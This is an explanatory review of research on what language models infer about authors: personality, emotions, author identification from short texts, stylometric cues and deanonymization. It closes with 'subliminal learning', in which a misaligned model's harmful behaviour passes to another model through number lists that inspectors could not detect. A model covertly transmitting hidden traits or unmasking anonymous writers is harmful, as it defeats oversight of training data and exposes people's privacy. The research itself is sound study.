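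Newer studies reach different conclusions about general-purpose models, but both can be true because one compares the models with human acquaintances and the other with specialized models. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, had models such as ChatGPT and Claude rate people from recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings agreed with questionnaires about as well as ratings by people who knew the participants, or better. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models without special training did worst of all the methods it compared, and that the more researchers adapted a model to the task, the better it agreed with questionnaires. Neither study shows that a model infers personality more accurately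 than a person who has the same text.

A questionnaire is a less certain measure of personality than a date of birth is of age. In the Facebook study, the models' and friends' ratings of conscientiousness agreed more with each other than either did with the users' own. Both may have reflected the impression a person makes rather than the trait itself, or the users may have been wrong about themselves.

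### Emotions and mental health

Language models have done well on two kinds of test that seem to measure insight into people's minds. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) used short stories about characters who hold false beliefs, drop hints or commit a faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on several of these tests but had trouble with faux pas. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel et al., 2025) used multiple-choice questions about how someone in a given situation would feel or should react, and the models outscored people on average.

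These tests don't measure whether a model can infer hidden traits of authors. The characters are fictional, the story supplies the relevant facts, and the test's designers decide which answer is right. Solving them requires knowledge of how people generally react, but a model inferring an author's mood has to find evidence of one person's feelings in text written for another purpose.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of 729 posts from the past year from 123 American social media users. The users marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people then labeled each post, three who matched the author in age group, sex and race and three who differed in at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic labeled the same screenshots, many of which included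 pictures.

Neither people nor models did well at identifying the emotions that authors had marked. Averaged over the emotions, the models' majority vote had an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for readers similar to the author and 0.28 for other readers. The models outperformed similar readers only because they found more of the emotions, 50 percent compared with 29 percent. When either group named an emotion, the author agreed 38 percent of the time.

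Majority voting probably made the human readers look less accurate than they were. If an author marks a post as joyful and three readers choose "joy", "excitement" and "optimism", no emotion gets two votes, so the group has no answer, even though one reader was right and the others were close. Among readers unlike the author, the median score for a post was zero. Individual readers similar to the author found 39 percent of the marked emotions on average, while their joint vote found 29 percent, although the two averages are calculated slightly differently. Models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so voting lowers their scores less. Even under majority voting, readers similar to the author did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

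Neither readers nor models could identify the author's emotions in some posts. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked it as love, excitement and optimism, which other readers could hardly distinguish from simple joy. Replies on Reddit were hard to judge without the conversation around them. Many authors marked a post as neutral although its wording seemed emotional. When readers and models succeeded, the author had usually been explicit, writing "happy" in a joyful post or "thank you" in a grateful one. Telling the models the author's age, sex and race made too little difference to matter in practice.

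The authors' labels are the best standard available here, but they may not match what the authors felt while typing. Participants looked back at posts up to a year old and marked the emotions they thought each post expressed. Li and colleagues also suspected that some participants had labeled carelessly, but they kept those posts because nobody can verify another person's report of their own feelings. Part of the disagreement between authors and readers may therefore come from errors in the labels. Such errors would lower the scores of both models and human readers, but would not by themselves explain why the models scored higher.

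Mental illness is the most sensitive trait that researchers have tried to infer this way. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, an announcement of a recent study of streams of thought and video diaries, reports that the models' personality ratings also predicted people's emotions and stress, and whether they had ever received a mental-health diagnosis or sought treatment. Some link is to be expected, because the neuroticism scale asks about worry and low mood, which are also symptoms of common disorders. A link across a group does not make the ratings accurate enough to diagnose any one person. Diagnoses are also an incomplete record of mental illness, since people get them only after seeing a clinician. If a model recognized depression in someone who had never sought help, that would count as a mistake in this test.

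## Naming the person who wrote a text

Long before language models, scholars tried to settle disputed authorship through stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, for example by counting common words. These methods compare the disputed text with samples of each candidate's writing. A language model may have been trained on the author's writing, so it can try to name the author without being given samples or a list of candidates.

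In one early report, a user of the LessWrong forum gave the base model of GPT-4, which few people outside OpenAI could use, a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned a probability of about 92 percent to next tokens that begin Gwern's name. Other users pointed out that this was an easy case. The comment's content made it clear which forum it came from, and Gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments there.

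The same user also tried a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the model gave her name a probability of only about 6 percent. That was still about 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after someone else's comment on the same post, so by this measure her comment supplied about 10 bits of evidence that she had written it. For Gwern the ratio was about 35, or 5 bits, because the model already rated him a fairly likely author of any comment in that discussion. Part of the 92 percent was therefore due to his prominence. With davinci-002, a weaker base model, both ratios were only about 4.

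People on such forums call this ability truesight, but they use the word loosely. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on Gwern's website also lists reports of models guessing where a photograph was taken or recognizing their own writing. Author identification is the narrower ability to name the person who wrote a text.

### Journalists test Claude

Author identification reached the newspapers in spring 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing chatbots with 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series. Claude named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other political writers. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she first announced the result on April 17.

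The opening of a political column greatly narrows down the likely authors, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel to identify her. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to someone else. To check that Claude wasn't using her account details, Piper ran the tests through the programming interface and had a friend repeat them on his computer. The results were the same.

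Other writers soon tried it. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,441 words of one unpublished text, 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also identified its writer Tom Chivers from part of his 2019 book. This test is weaker because the book could have been in Claude's training data.

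In the most surprising case, Claude reliably named a little-known blogger from two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move. The blogger, Stevens, reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that he thinks he had published at most three passing remarks on the subject. His prompt told Claude that it had already identified the author from other writing, which restricts the candidates to people whose writing Claude knows, but the prompt without the two paragraphs did not produce his name. By contrast, Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that people who aren't famous can still write anonymously.

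Trials like these show that the ability exists, but not how common it is, because people Claude fails to name have less reason to write about it. They also don't measure how often Claude credits a well-known writer with someone else's text, as it did at least once when it named Piper as the author of something a friend of hers had written. One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude might guess her because she was known for testing models this way, but that is unlikely to explain the first results, since she had kept the test secret until a model passed it.

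### One text and no list of candidates

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) measured how well language models can name the person who wrote a text, using 18,677 texts. Given one text at a time, each model had to name the author, explain its answer and state its confidence, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The researchers used only texts that had never been public or that appeared online after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, to avoid texts that a model could have seen with the author's name attached.

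The largest group is 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers and a former program co-chair of the conference, ran this part alone so that no one else on the team saw the reviews. The strongest model was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

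| Texts | Number | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Unpublished reviews contributed by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| New research papers on language processing | 90 | 46% | 43% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |

For the papers, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named any co-author. For the ICML reviews, they accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Fable scored 50 percent under exact matching. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named 22 percent of the ICML reviewers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in the test, named 5 percent.

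These averages depend on whose writing is in the sample. On Reddit, Fable named the account behind 69 percent of comments by people who had written more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year. The figure was 13 percent for people who had written 1 to 50, and 2 percent for people who had written none. Fable identified the account for 79 percent of comments in a forum for C++ programmers, but only 13 percent in a forum for questions about anthropology. A sample of ordinary Reddit users would therefore give a much lower figure than 31 percent.

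The pattern was similar for 206 new short stories and novel excerpts. Fable named every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the website Goodreads, half of those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4 percent of those without a profile there. It also did better on longer texts, identifying who wrote 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words.

Fable's stated confidence usually indicated when it was right. On the public texts, it was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 17 percent and an accuracy of 27 percent. But for the quarter of texts where it stated a confidence of at least 25 percent, it was right 87 percent of the time. If the 27 and 87 percent figures cover the same texts, that quarter contained about four fifths of its correct answers, and it was right about only 7 percent of the rest. DeepSeek's model stated the highest confidence of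 any model but was usually wrong.

### What the text contributes

Reviewers who cite their own papers are easier to identify. Of 1,559 reviews from journals that publish them, 106 cited the reviewer's own papers, and Fable named the reviewer in 80 percent of those cases. It named the reviewer in 17 percent of the rest. That 17 percent is too low as a measure of what Fable can do with human writing, because a commercial detector classed about half of all the journal reviews as AI-generated, and the models could hardly ever name the reviewers who submitted those.

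A model might also name a paper's author just from information about who works on the topic. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 papers that the detector classed as human writing. They gave Opus either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. They told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. At least one of the two researchers was an author for 12 percent of the papers when Opus had the keywords, and for 53 percent when it had the title and abstract. When Opus had the full text and tried to name the author, it was right for 76 percent.

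Desai and colleagues conclude that topic alone is not enough to identify an author. But the 53 percent suggests that much of the success with papers comes from knowing who studies a particular problem, which specialists also know. The test can't cleanly separate topic from style, since authors write titles and abstracts in their own words too.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus's accuracy fell from 41 to about 15 percent on the contributed reviews and from 17 to 10 percent on Reddit comments, but only from 35 to 31 percent on the full set of 120 papers. So wording seems to matter a lot for reviews and very little for papers, where the ideas and subject remain recognizable. Some of the drop may have occurred because the rewritten texts are AI prose, and the models were generally bad at naming the people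 behind AI prose.

### Familiarity predicts success

Nobody outside the companies that make these models can search the training data to see how much of a person's writing it contains. Desai and colleagues instead gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the ratings.

This rating predicted success well. Opus named the author for 92 percent of the stories by writers it rated very familiar, 20 percent of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by writers it rated unfamiliar. Fable named 76 percent of the ICML reviewers it rated 3 and none of those it rated 0. Across all kinds of text, people Opus rated at least 1.5 wrote 45 percent of the texts but accounted for about 90 percent of its correct answers, so it was about eleven times as likely to be right about a text by one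 of them as about a text by anyone else.

On Reddit, Opus's familiarity rating also predicted which accounts Opus would identify better than a count of each person's recent posts did. In pairs of one identified and one unidentified account, the identified account had the higher rating 89 percent of the time and the higher post count 78 percent of the time (counting ties as half). Recent activity is only a rough guide to what the training data contained, since a company may have used one forum more than another.

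More reasoning helped most when an author was slightly familiar to the model. The researchers varied the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, using 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts. Fable was right about nearly 90 percent of the comments from very familiar accounts at every setting. For accounts it rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at the lowest setting to 38 or 44 percent at the highest. The paper gives both figures, perhaps because the second comes from a matched comparison between the two settings. For unfamiliar accounts, its accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8 percent.

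Desai and colleagues compare this to research on factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. If the same explanation applies here, the model has stored something about the writer but needs several attempts to retrieve it. The evidence on slightly familiar accounts covers only 19 of them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### People guessing the authors of papers

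Desai and colleagues did not test human readers, but Gloire and Mitra (2026) did, on an easier task. Their study, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, concerns the practice of hiding authors' names from a paper's reviewers. They showed twenty graduate researchers in machine learning the titles and abstracts of five papers each. For each paper, the participants divided their confidence among its last author and four other candidates who worked on similar topics.

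The participants ranked the true author first in 11 percent of cases. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, did so in 42 and 40 percent of cases on papers that appeared after their training data ended. Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement over people.

That description makes the models look better than they were, because random guessing among five candidates would be right 20 percent of the time. The models scored about twice that, and the people scored below it. If the 100 human judgments were independent, random guessing would give a score as low as their 11 percent less than 2 percent of the time.

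In the full rankings, participants put the true author last in 39 percent of cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. Guessing would have given results near chance, so something must have pushed the true author down. Perhaps participants favored names they recognized, and the wrong candidates were better known. Or perhaps they gave several unfamiliar names a score of zero, and the analysis put the true author at the bottom of the tie. Either way, the 11 percent figure is a poor estimate of how well researchers can recognize a colleague's work.

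The comparison has other weaknesses. The people judged only machine-learning papers, while the models' scores cover thousands of papers from many fields, and Qwen identified medical authors more often than computer scientists. The scores also depended on the choice of wrong candidates. Qwen's score rose to 69 percent when these came from unrelated fields, and Llama's fell to 37 percent when Gloire and Mitra used a different database to find more similar ones. A model can do this task using what it has learned about each candidate's research, without recognizing anyone's prose.

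Two of Gloire and Mitra's results seem to conflict with those of Desai and colleagues, but the difference in tasks may explain both. The first is that the models identified senior and junior authors about equally well. With a list of names, a model does not have to recall an obscure name by itself, which may be the hardest part when there is no list. The second is that another round of deliberation, in which one model revised another's ranking, lowered accuracy to 35 percent. An abstract contains little evidence about its author, and rereading it adds none, but a longer search of memory may help with a long text by a writer the model only partly remembers.

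### Recognizing a writer and reading a stranger

A model can't name a person whose name it has never encountered, however much it can infer about them. Opus's failure to name the unknown writers of the 91 stories therefore isn't evidence that it missed their age, education or mood. Naming an author and inferring a stranger's traits are different abilities, and success at one is only weak evidence of the other.

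An experiment with imitations supports the view that models rely on stored knowledge of particular people to name authors. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. Opus then tried to identify the user from these imitations. It succeeded with at least one imitation for 45 percent of the accounts that it had both rated familiar and identified from real comments. It never succeeded for accounts that it had neither rated familiar nor identified. This suggests that the model connects a username with what the person writes about and how they write. The test doesn't show that the imitations would convince a human reader, because the same model wrote and judged them.

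Piper's trials with her friends fall between the two abilities. She gave Claude messages by a close friend who had published little under her own name. Claude could not name the friend, but it guessed two of the friend's close friends, who were in the same private chat group. Given messages from another friend, it also named someone in the same circle. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from their subculture. If so, Claude correctly inferred which group an unfamiliar writer belonged to and then named a member it knew.

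A third ability is linking two accounts that belong to the same person, which the model can do without knowing the person in advance. In *Large-scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gave language models web search and pools of candidates, and used the models to match users across platforms. In that setting, facts that people state about themselves, such as a job or a hometown, can connect two profiles even if the writing style differs. The result matters for privacy, but it is poor evidence that the models are unusually sensitive to style.

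A fair human comparison for Fable's performance on Reddit would be a forum regular who has read a user's posts for years and then sees a new one without the username. Many people can recognize a friend's emails or a favorite columnist's writing this way. No study has compared the models with readers who know the authors that well, so much of the models' lead may come from having read the writing of far more people. The same advantage in long-term memory helps them predict the next word.

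## Which cues carry the information, and whether language can describe them

We can't tell which cues in a text a model used just from its success at inferring the author's sex or name. If the cue was a mention of a husband, or a habit of writing "whilst", someone could point it out to human readers, who could then use it themselves. Other cues might be much harder to pass on, and people might have no words for some of them.

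### The argument that models are confined to human description

A language model can seem limited to what language can describe. The argument is that a model learns only from text, and text contains only what people noticed and wrote down. If so, a model could combine observations that no one person had put together, but it couldn't find a pattern that everyone had missed.

The first premise holds for models trained only on text, but many current models also learn from images. The second premise is wrong, because writers also leave evidence about themselves without meaning to. Nobody decides to use "of" 28 times per thousand words instead of 31, but every text has some such rate, and it may vary with the writer's age, education or mood. Training pushes a model to use any regularity that improves its predictions, whether or not the writer was aware of it.

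This reply removes the argument for confinement, but it doesn't show that models have found patterns that language can't describe. For example, how often a writer uses "of" is easy to describe once someone has counted it.

Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that a text-only model's good answers can't prove that it knows something inexpressible. Researchers can test such a model only with questions and answers in words. If a task can be put into words, some solution to it could in principle come from text, even if that solution is just an enormous table of questions and answers.

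An author's hidden traits are easy to name in ordinary words, such as "male" or "about 40", but the evidence used to infer them might be hard to describe. Trott uses faces as an example. Most people recognize a friend at once, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to recognize them.

Trott also cites research on smell that complicates the idea that some patterns can't be described. English speakers agree less on names for smells than on names for things they see, but speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, agree equally well on both. So a language may lack a word because its speakers haven't needed it, not because no language could express the idea.

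### Four grades of cue

Cues differ in how much a description of them would demand of a human reader.

| Grade of cue | What a description would consist of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | A remark in the text, perhaps combined with general knowledge | A complaint about a "hook turn", which suggests Melbourne |
| Overlooked habit | A sentence about the writing that a reader can check | Curly and straight apostrophes in the same story |
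| Weighted list | Hundreds or thousands of checkable features, with a number for each | The rates of the 500 most common words |
| Nameless pattern | Nothing in terms that people currently have | Uncertain for human writing |

A weighted list counts as a description here, rather than a nameless pattern, only if a person could recognize each item on it in a text. Without this requirement, a list could trivially describe anything a neural network does, because the network is itself a long list of weights. "Uses 'of' often" meets the requirement, but "produces a high value in unit 2,071 of layer 14" doesn't unless someone can work out which feature of the text makes the value high.

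A cue can also change grade. A nameless pattern becomes an overlooked habit once someone finds a concept for it.

### Stated facts and the skilled investigator

Lermen and colleagues, who used models to match users across platforms, claim that models threaten anonymity mainly by making investigation cheap. They think a skilled investigator would recognize the same signals their models use. If this were true of all inferences about authors, facts and checkable habits would be enough to explain them.

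Their method supports the claim for their own task. A model first summarized a user's posts as a profile of stated and inferred facts about the person's background, career and interests. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then gave the profile to an agent (a model that can act, in this case by searching the web), which tried to find the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Because it worked from the profile, it could use only what the first model had put into words about the user.

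A second experiment indicates roughly how much explicit reasoning contributed. To match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, the researchers converted written summaries into lists of numbers and looked for the most similar pairs. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of proposed matches were correct, this method found 4.4 percent of the true matches. When models then compared the leading candidates by reasoning about them, the figure rose to 45.1 percent.

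These results show that describable cues are enough to identify many people, at least among users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so had little interest in hiding their identities. They can't show whether a model that reads the posts themselves also uses other cues, because the agent received only what the summarizing model could express. That model may also have inferred some facts in its summary, such as a user's age, from cues it didn't mention.

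### Habits that readers overlook

In the study by Desai and colleagues, models had to list their observations, each with a quotation, before naming an author. Many of these observations were about habits that anyone could check. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed a story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates because of its sentences without subjects, sentences beginning with "For", threatening speech without quotation marks, and a theme typical of her. It recognized a journal reviewer partly from his British spelling with slightly foreign syntax, although he had also described himself as a wellbeing researcher.

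The models also described habits that few readers would notice in the writing of other language models. According to their explanations, OpenAI's GPT models use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in lists. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. A reader who knows these habits can check for them in seconds.

A combination of common writing habits can identify a person, though a single habit rarely does. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, recounts how twelve expressions, including some as common as "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. If one writer in five used each expression, and the twelve were independent, only one writer in 244 million would use them all. Real habits are correlated, so the true figure would be far less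 extreme.

### Long lists of weights

A careful reader can check twelve expressions by hand. Stylometry usually works with far more, and a classic method that Mikros describes, Burrows's Delta, shows what the resulting description looks like. The method first measures how unusual the rate of each common word is:

z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation of the rate

It then compares two texts by averaging the differences between their z values:

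Delta = average over all words of |z in text 1 − z in text 2|

Suppose a disputed letter has z values of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for three words, and a sample of one candidate's writing has 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and Delta is their mean, 0.3. A second candidate with values of −0.6, 0.7 and −0.4 has a Delta of 1.13 and is the less likely author.

The method relies mainly on function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers choose mostly without thinking and find hard to disguise. Mikros also cites evidence that the overall pattern of deviations distinguishes authors, rather than the size of any one deviation. The complete description is therefore a long table in which no entry stands out. A person can understand every entry but can't estimate a letter's Delta just by reading the letter.

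The clearest test of whether such lists could explain a language model's advantage over people concerns the sex of bloggers. A Llama base model judged it correctly in about 80 percent of pairs of posts, compared with 60 percent for human readers. *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues, 2006), which described the same blog collection, had already reported about 80 percent accuracy for a program that mostly weighted word counts. The two figures of 80 percent aren't directly comparable, because the program could use everything a blogger had posted, an average of around 35 posts and 7,000 words, while the Llama model had a single post by each of two people.

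*Blog Data Showdown* (Sinshaw, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, using a different collection of 3,232 blog posts and classifying one post at a time. The best program gave more weight to words that were frequent in the post and rare elsewhere, and was right 78 percent of the time. A neural network that received each post as 512 numbers from a language encoder was right 74 percent of the time. Adding an input for whether the post contained phrases such as "my wife" or "my husband" raised this to only 75 percent.

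Judging whether a man or a woman wrote a single post is harder than picking out the man's post from a pair. If the scores that a program assigns to men's and women's posts follow bell curves of equal width, 78 percent on single posts corresponds to about 86 percent on pairs. The program that scored 78 percent used the words most closely linked with the authors' sex, and its score is too high if the test posts were used to choose those words. The best word-count program that didn't select words this way scored 70 percent, which corresponds to 77 percent on pairs. The Llama model's 80 percent lies between these two estimates for pairs.

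This comparison is rough because the posts and their authors were different. But it gives no reason to think that the Llama model needed anything beyond weighted word counts to beat the readers. The readers may have lacked only the right weights. Unlike the Llama model, though, the programs Sinshaw and colleagues tested were trained on labeled posts.

Even so, a reader would learn little from the weights. The best program apparently combined about 1,000 selected words into 100 scores, which take up to 100,000 weights to write out.

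Neural models use more than word counts, though. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages. For each of 21,002 texts, a model had to find others by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best neural model placed at least one correct match in its top five for 25.8 percent of the texts, compared with 19.7 percent for the best non-neural method, which compares short strings of characters. The gap was wider in English (27.0 versus 14.9 percent), but in Arabic the character method did slightly better than the leading neural models.

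Huang and colleagues conclude that neural models capture regularities in an author's writing beyond the overlap in wording. But those regularities may come from topic rather than style, because people often return to the same subjects, and a neural model can recognize that two posts are about the same football match even if they share few words. The character method also used generic weights, and it might have done better with weights adjusted to distinguish authors.

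The study's other test, deciding whether two texts have the same author, has a similar problem. The best neural model had an equal error rate of 7.6 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for the best simple method. But the test compares each text with every candidate, and if the texts and candidates both have the benchmark's overall mix of languages, about 87 percent of the pairs are in two different languages. A model can reject most of those pairs without using any information about style.

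### Separating style from content

To find out which cues a model uses, researchers can remove some of them and measure how much its accuracy falls. *Truesight* proposes several such controls, each removing something different, but reports no results for them. Other studies have tried some of these controls.

Masking replaces names, places, organizations and web addresses with placeholders, which removes many stated facts but leaves the topic and style. In the tests described earlier, masking made GPT-4 much worse at inferring location, but GPT-3.5 judged sex almost as well after profiles containing revealing words were excluded. Inferring location therefore seems to depend heavily on explicit details, whereas evidence of sex is spread throughout the text.

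Keeping only the function words instead removes nearly all the content. A related method replaces every word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog slept" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. Sinshaw and colleagues report that Mukherjee and Liu reached 89 percent accuracy on the same 3,232 posts using such sequences. That is 11 points higher than Sinshaw and colleagues' own best result, so the exact figure calls for some caution. If it is even roughly right, grammar alone carries a lot of information about a blogger's sex. Each sequence can be described in words, but a program needs a great many of them.

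Shuffling a text's sentences destroys the order of the argument but leaves every word count unchanged, so a program that only counts words would give the same answer. If a language model becomes less accurate on the shuffled text, it must have been using how the writer develops a point. If its accuracy doesn't drop, it could be relying on word counts, grammar or any other feature found within single sentences.

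Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its content. In the rewriting test by Desai and colleagues, stories, like research papers, were hard to disguise. For 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct author for 32 of the originals and an average of 27.5 after rewriting. A well-known novelist's characters and themes may be enough to identify the novelist, though some of the original phrasing could also have survived.

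Mikros's review suggests that a language model's rewrite is likely to lose the irregularities that distinguish one person's writing from another's, because language models tend toward average, grammatically standard prose. But a single rewrite can remove habits that readers overlook, weighted lists of cues, and patterns that have no name. The drop in accuracy on rewritten peer reviews therefore doesn't show whether anyone could have described the cues in the original wording.

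### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Models can explain their attributions, and the explanations are usually easy to follow, but even a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the attribution. If the explanations were accurate, they would name every cue, which would show that language can describe them.

Desai and colleagues compared explanations from different models that had judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A judge model matched the points in each pair of explanations, and the researchers calculated an agreement score:

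F1 = 2 × shared points / (2 × shared points + unmatched points)

If one explanation has eight points and the other has ten, and six points appear in both, then six points are unmatched and the score is 12/18, or 0.67.

Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on who had supplied the ideas for 98 percent of 2,854 documents. When both cited the same evidence, they drew the same conclusion from it for the same reason 68 percent of the time. Their average score for shared evidence was 0.85, but only 0.56 for the evidence that each named as decisive. Either the two models often decide for different reasons, or their accounts of what decided the matter are unreliable. Opus itself did the scoring, and the two people who checked a small sample of its work saw its groupings first, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

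The cues the models cite also match what other researchers have found in AI writing. The models treat hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, openly stated morals as a sign that an AI came up with the ideas, and precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. This match is good evidence that the cues exist, but a model could cite a real cue without having used it to reach its answer.

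The explanations are also mostly true for human authors. Gemini, with web search, found support for 95.9 percent of 5,414 checkable claims that four models had made about peer reviewers. Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the review's layout. This may be because specialized content identifies reviewers, or because a model that recognizes a reviewer has more specific things to write about them, while one that is guessing falls back on the layout.

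Repeated trials show that a model can also cite evidence for the wrong author. Fable was asked five times to attribute the same Reddit comments, each time with observations pointing to the author. It gave the same name all five times for only 33 percent of the comments, and when its answer changed, it mostly switched from one wrong name to another.

A better test is to change the cited cue and see whether the answer changes. In 9.5 percent of Opus's explanations of fully human texts, the reason given was that the text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were widespread. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. At that rate, about 20 of these documents would have had such an explanation. Yet Opus switched from "human" to "AI" on only one document for the prose and two for the ideas, and it switched just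 as often when the researchers reran the unchanged texts.

So Opus usually had enough evidence for its verdict without the date. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on dates when judging ideas. After the change, it switched 29 of its 190 verdicts to "AI", compared with 8 when it simply judged the same texts again.

For texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, asking Sol to list and weigh its observations before answering raised its accuracy on the ideas from 84 to 95 percent. Its accuracy on the prose stayed at about 74 percent. Listing the evidence seems to help a model judge what a text is about, but not how it reads. It may not have helped with the prose because Sol was already using the features it could describe, or because it relied on features it couldn't list. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

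### Hidden traits in lists of numbers

The best evidence that text can carry information no reader could describe comes from text written by models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were plain lists of up to ten numbers between 0 and 999, and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, which had never received the instruction, on 10,000 of them.

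When the researchers asked the second copy for its favorite animal in various ways, it named the owl 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect. The method also worked for other animals and for trees.

Harmful behavior also passed through numbers. The researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 that had become generally hostile and harmful after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output and trained another model on the rest. That model gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions. The original model gave none, and models trained on numbers from ordinary teacher models stayed below 1 percent.

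Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by inspecting the numbers, and neither could the language models they asked to classify the numbers. They also put many of the lists into the prompt of a model that would have picked up the preference if trained on them, but the model did not pick it up from the prompt.

The trait passed reliably only between models with the same or very similar starting weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not give Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, a preference for owls. The trait could pass in either direction between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues report began from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden reference to owls, since any sufficiently capable model should have been able to learn from one.

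A theorem in the paper explains why the starting weights matter. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the owl-loving teacher. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs, including those that have nothing to do with owls, then differ from the original model's by about J d. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small training step toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

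s = α × Jᵀ J d

where α is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = α × |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. Unless the overlap is zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher learned.

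For example, a model might have just two weights, which rise by 1 and 2 when it learns to love owls. One output, the probability of some number, goes up by 3 for each unit of the first weight and down by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's version of this output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 higher than the original. A student that learns to match it changes its weights in the proportion 3 to −1. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap with the teacher's change is still positive, at 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1.

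The theorem guarantees only the direction of a single small step, not a large effect, and it assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full output. In practice, students take many steps and train on filtered lists of sampled numbers. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small teacher network to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained a student, using only images of random noise, to imitate three additional teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student recognized more than half of the digits in a standard test, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

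Later studies looked for the signal in the numbers. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed that some tokens are entangled. A model's last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the trait could pass without this entanglement. The effect depended mainly on a small share of positions where teachers with different favorite animals would have chosen different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

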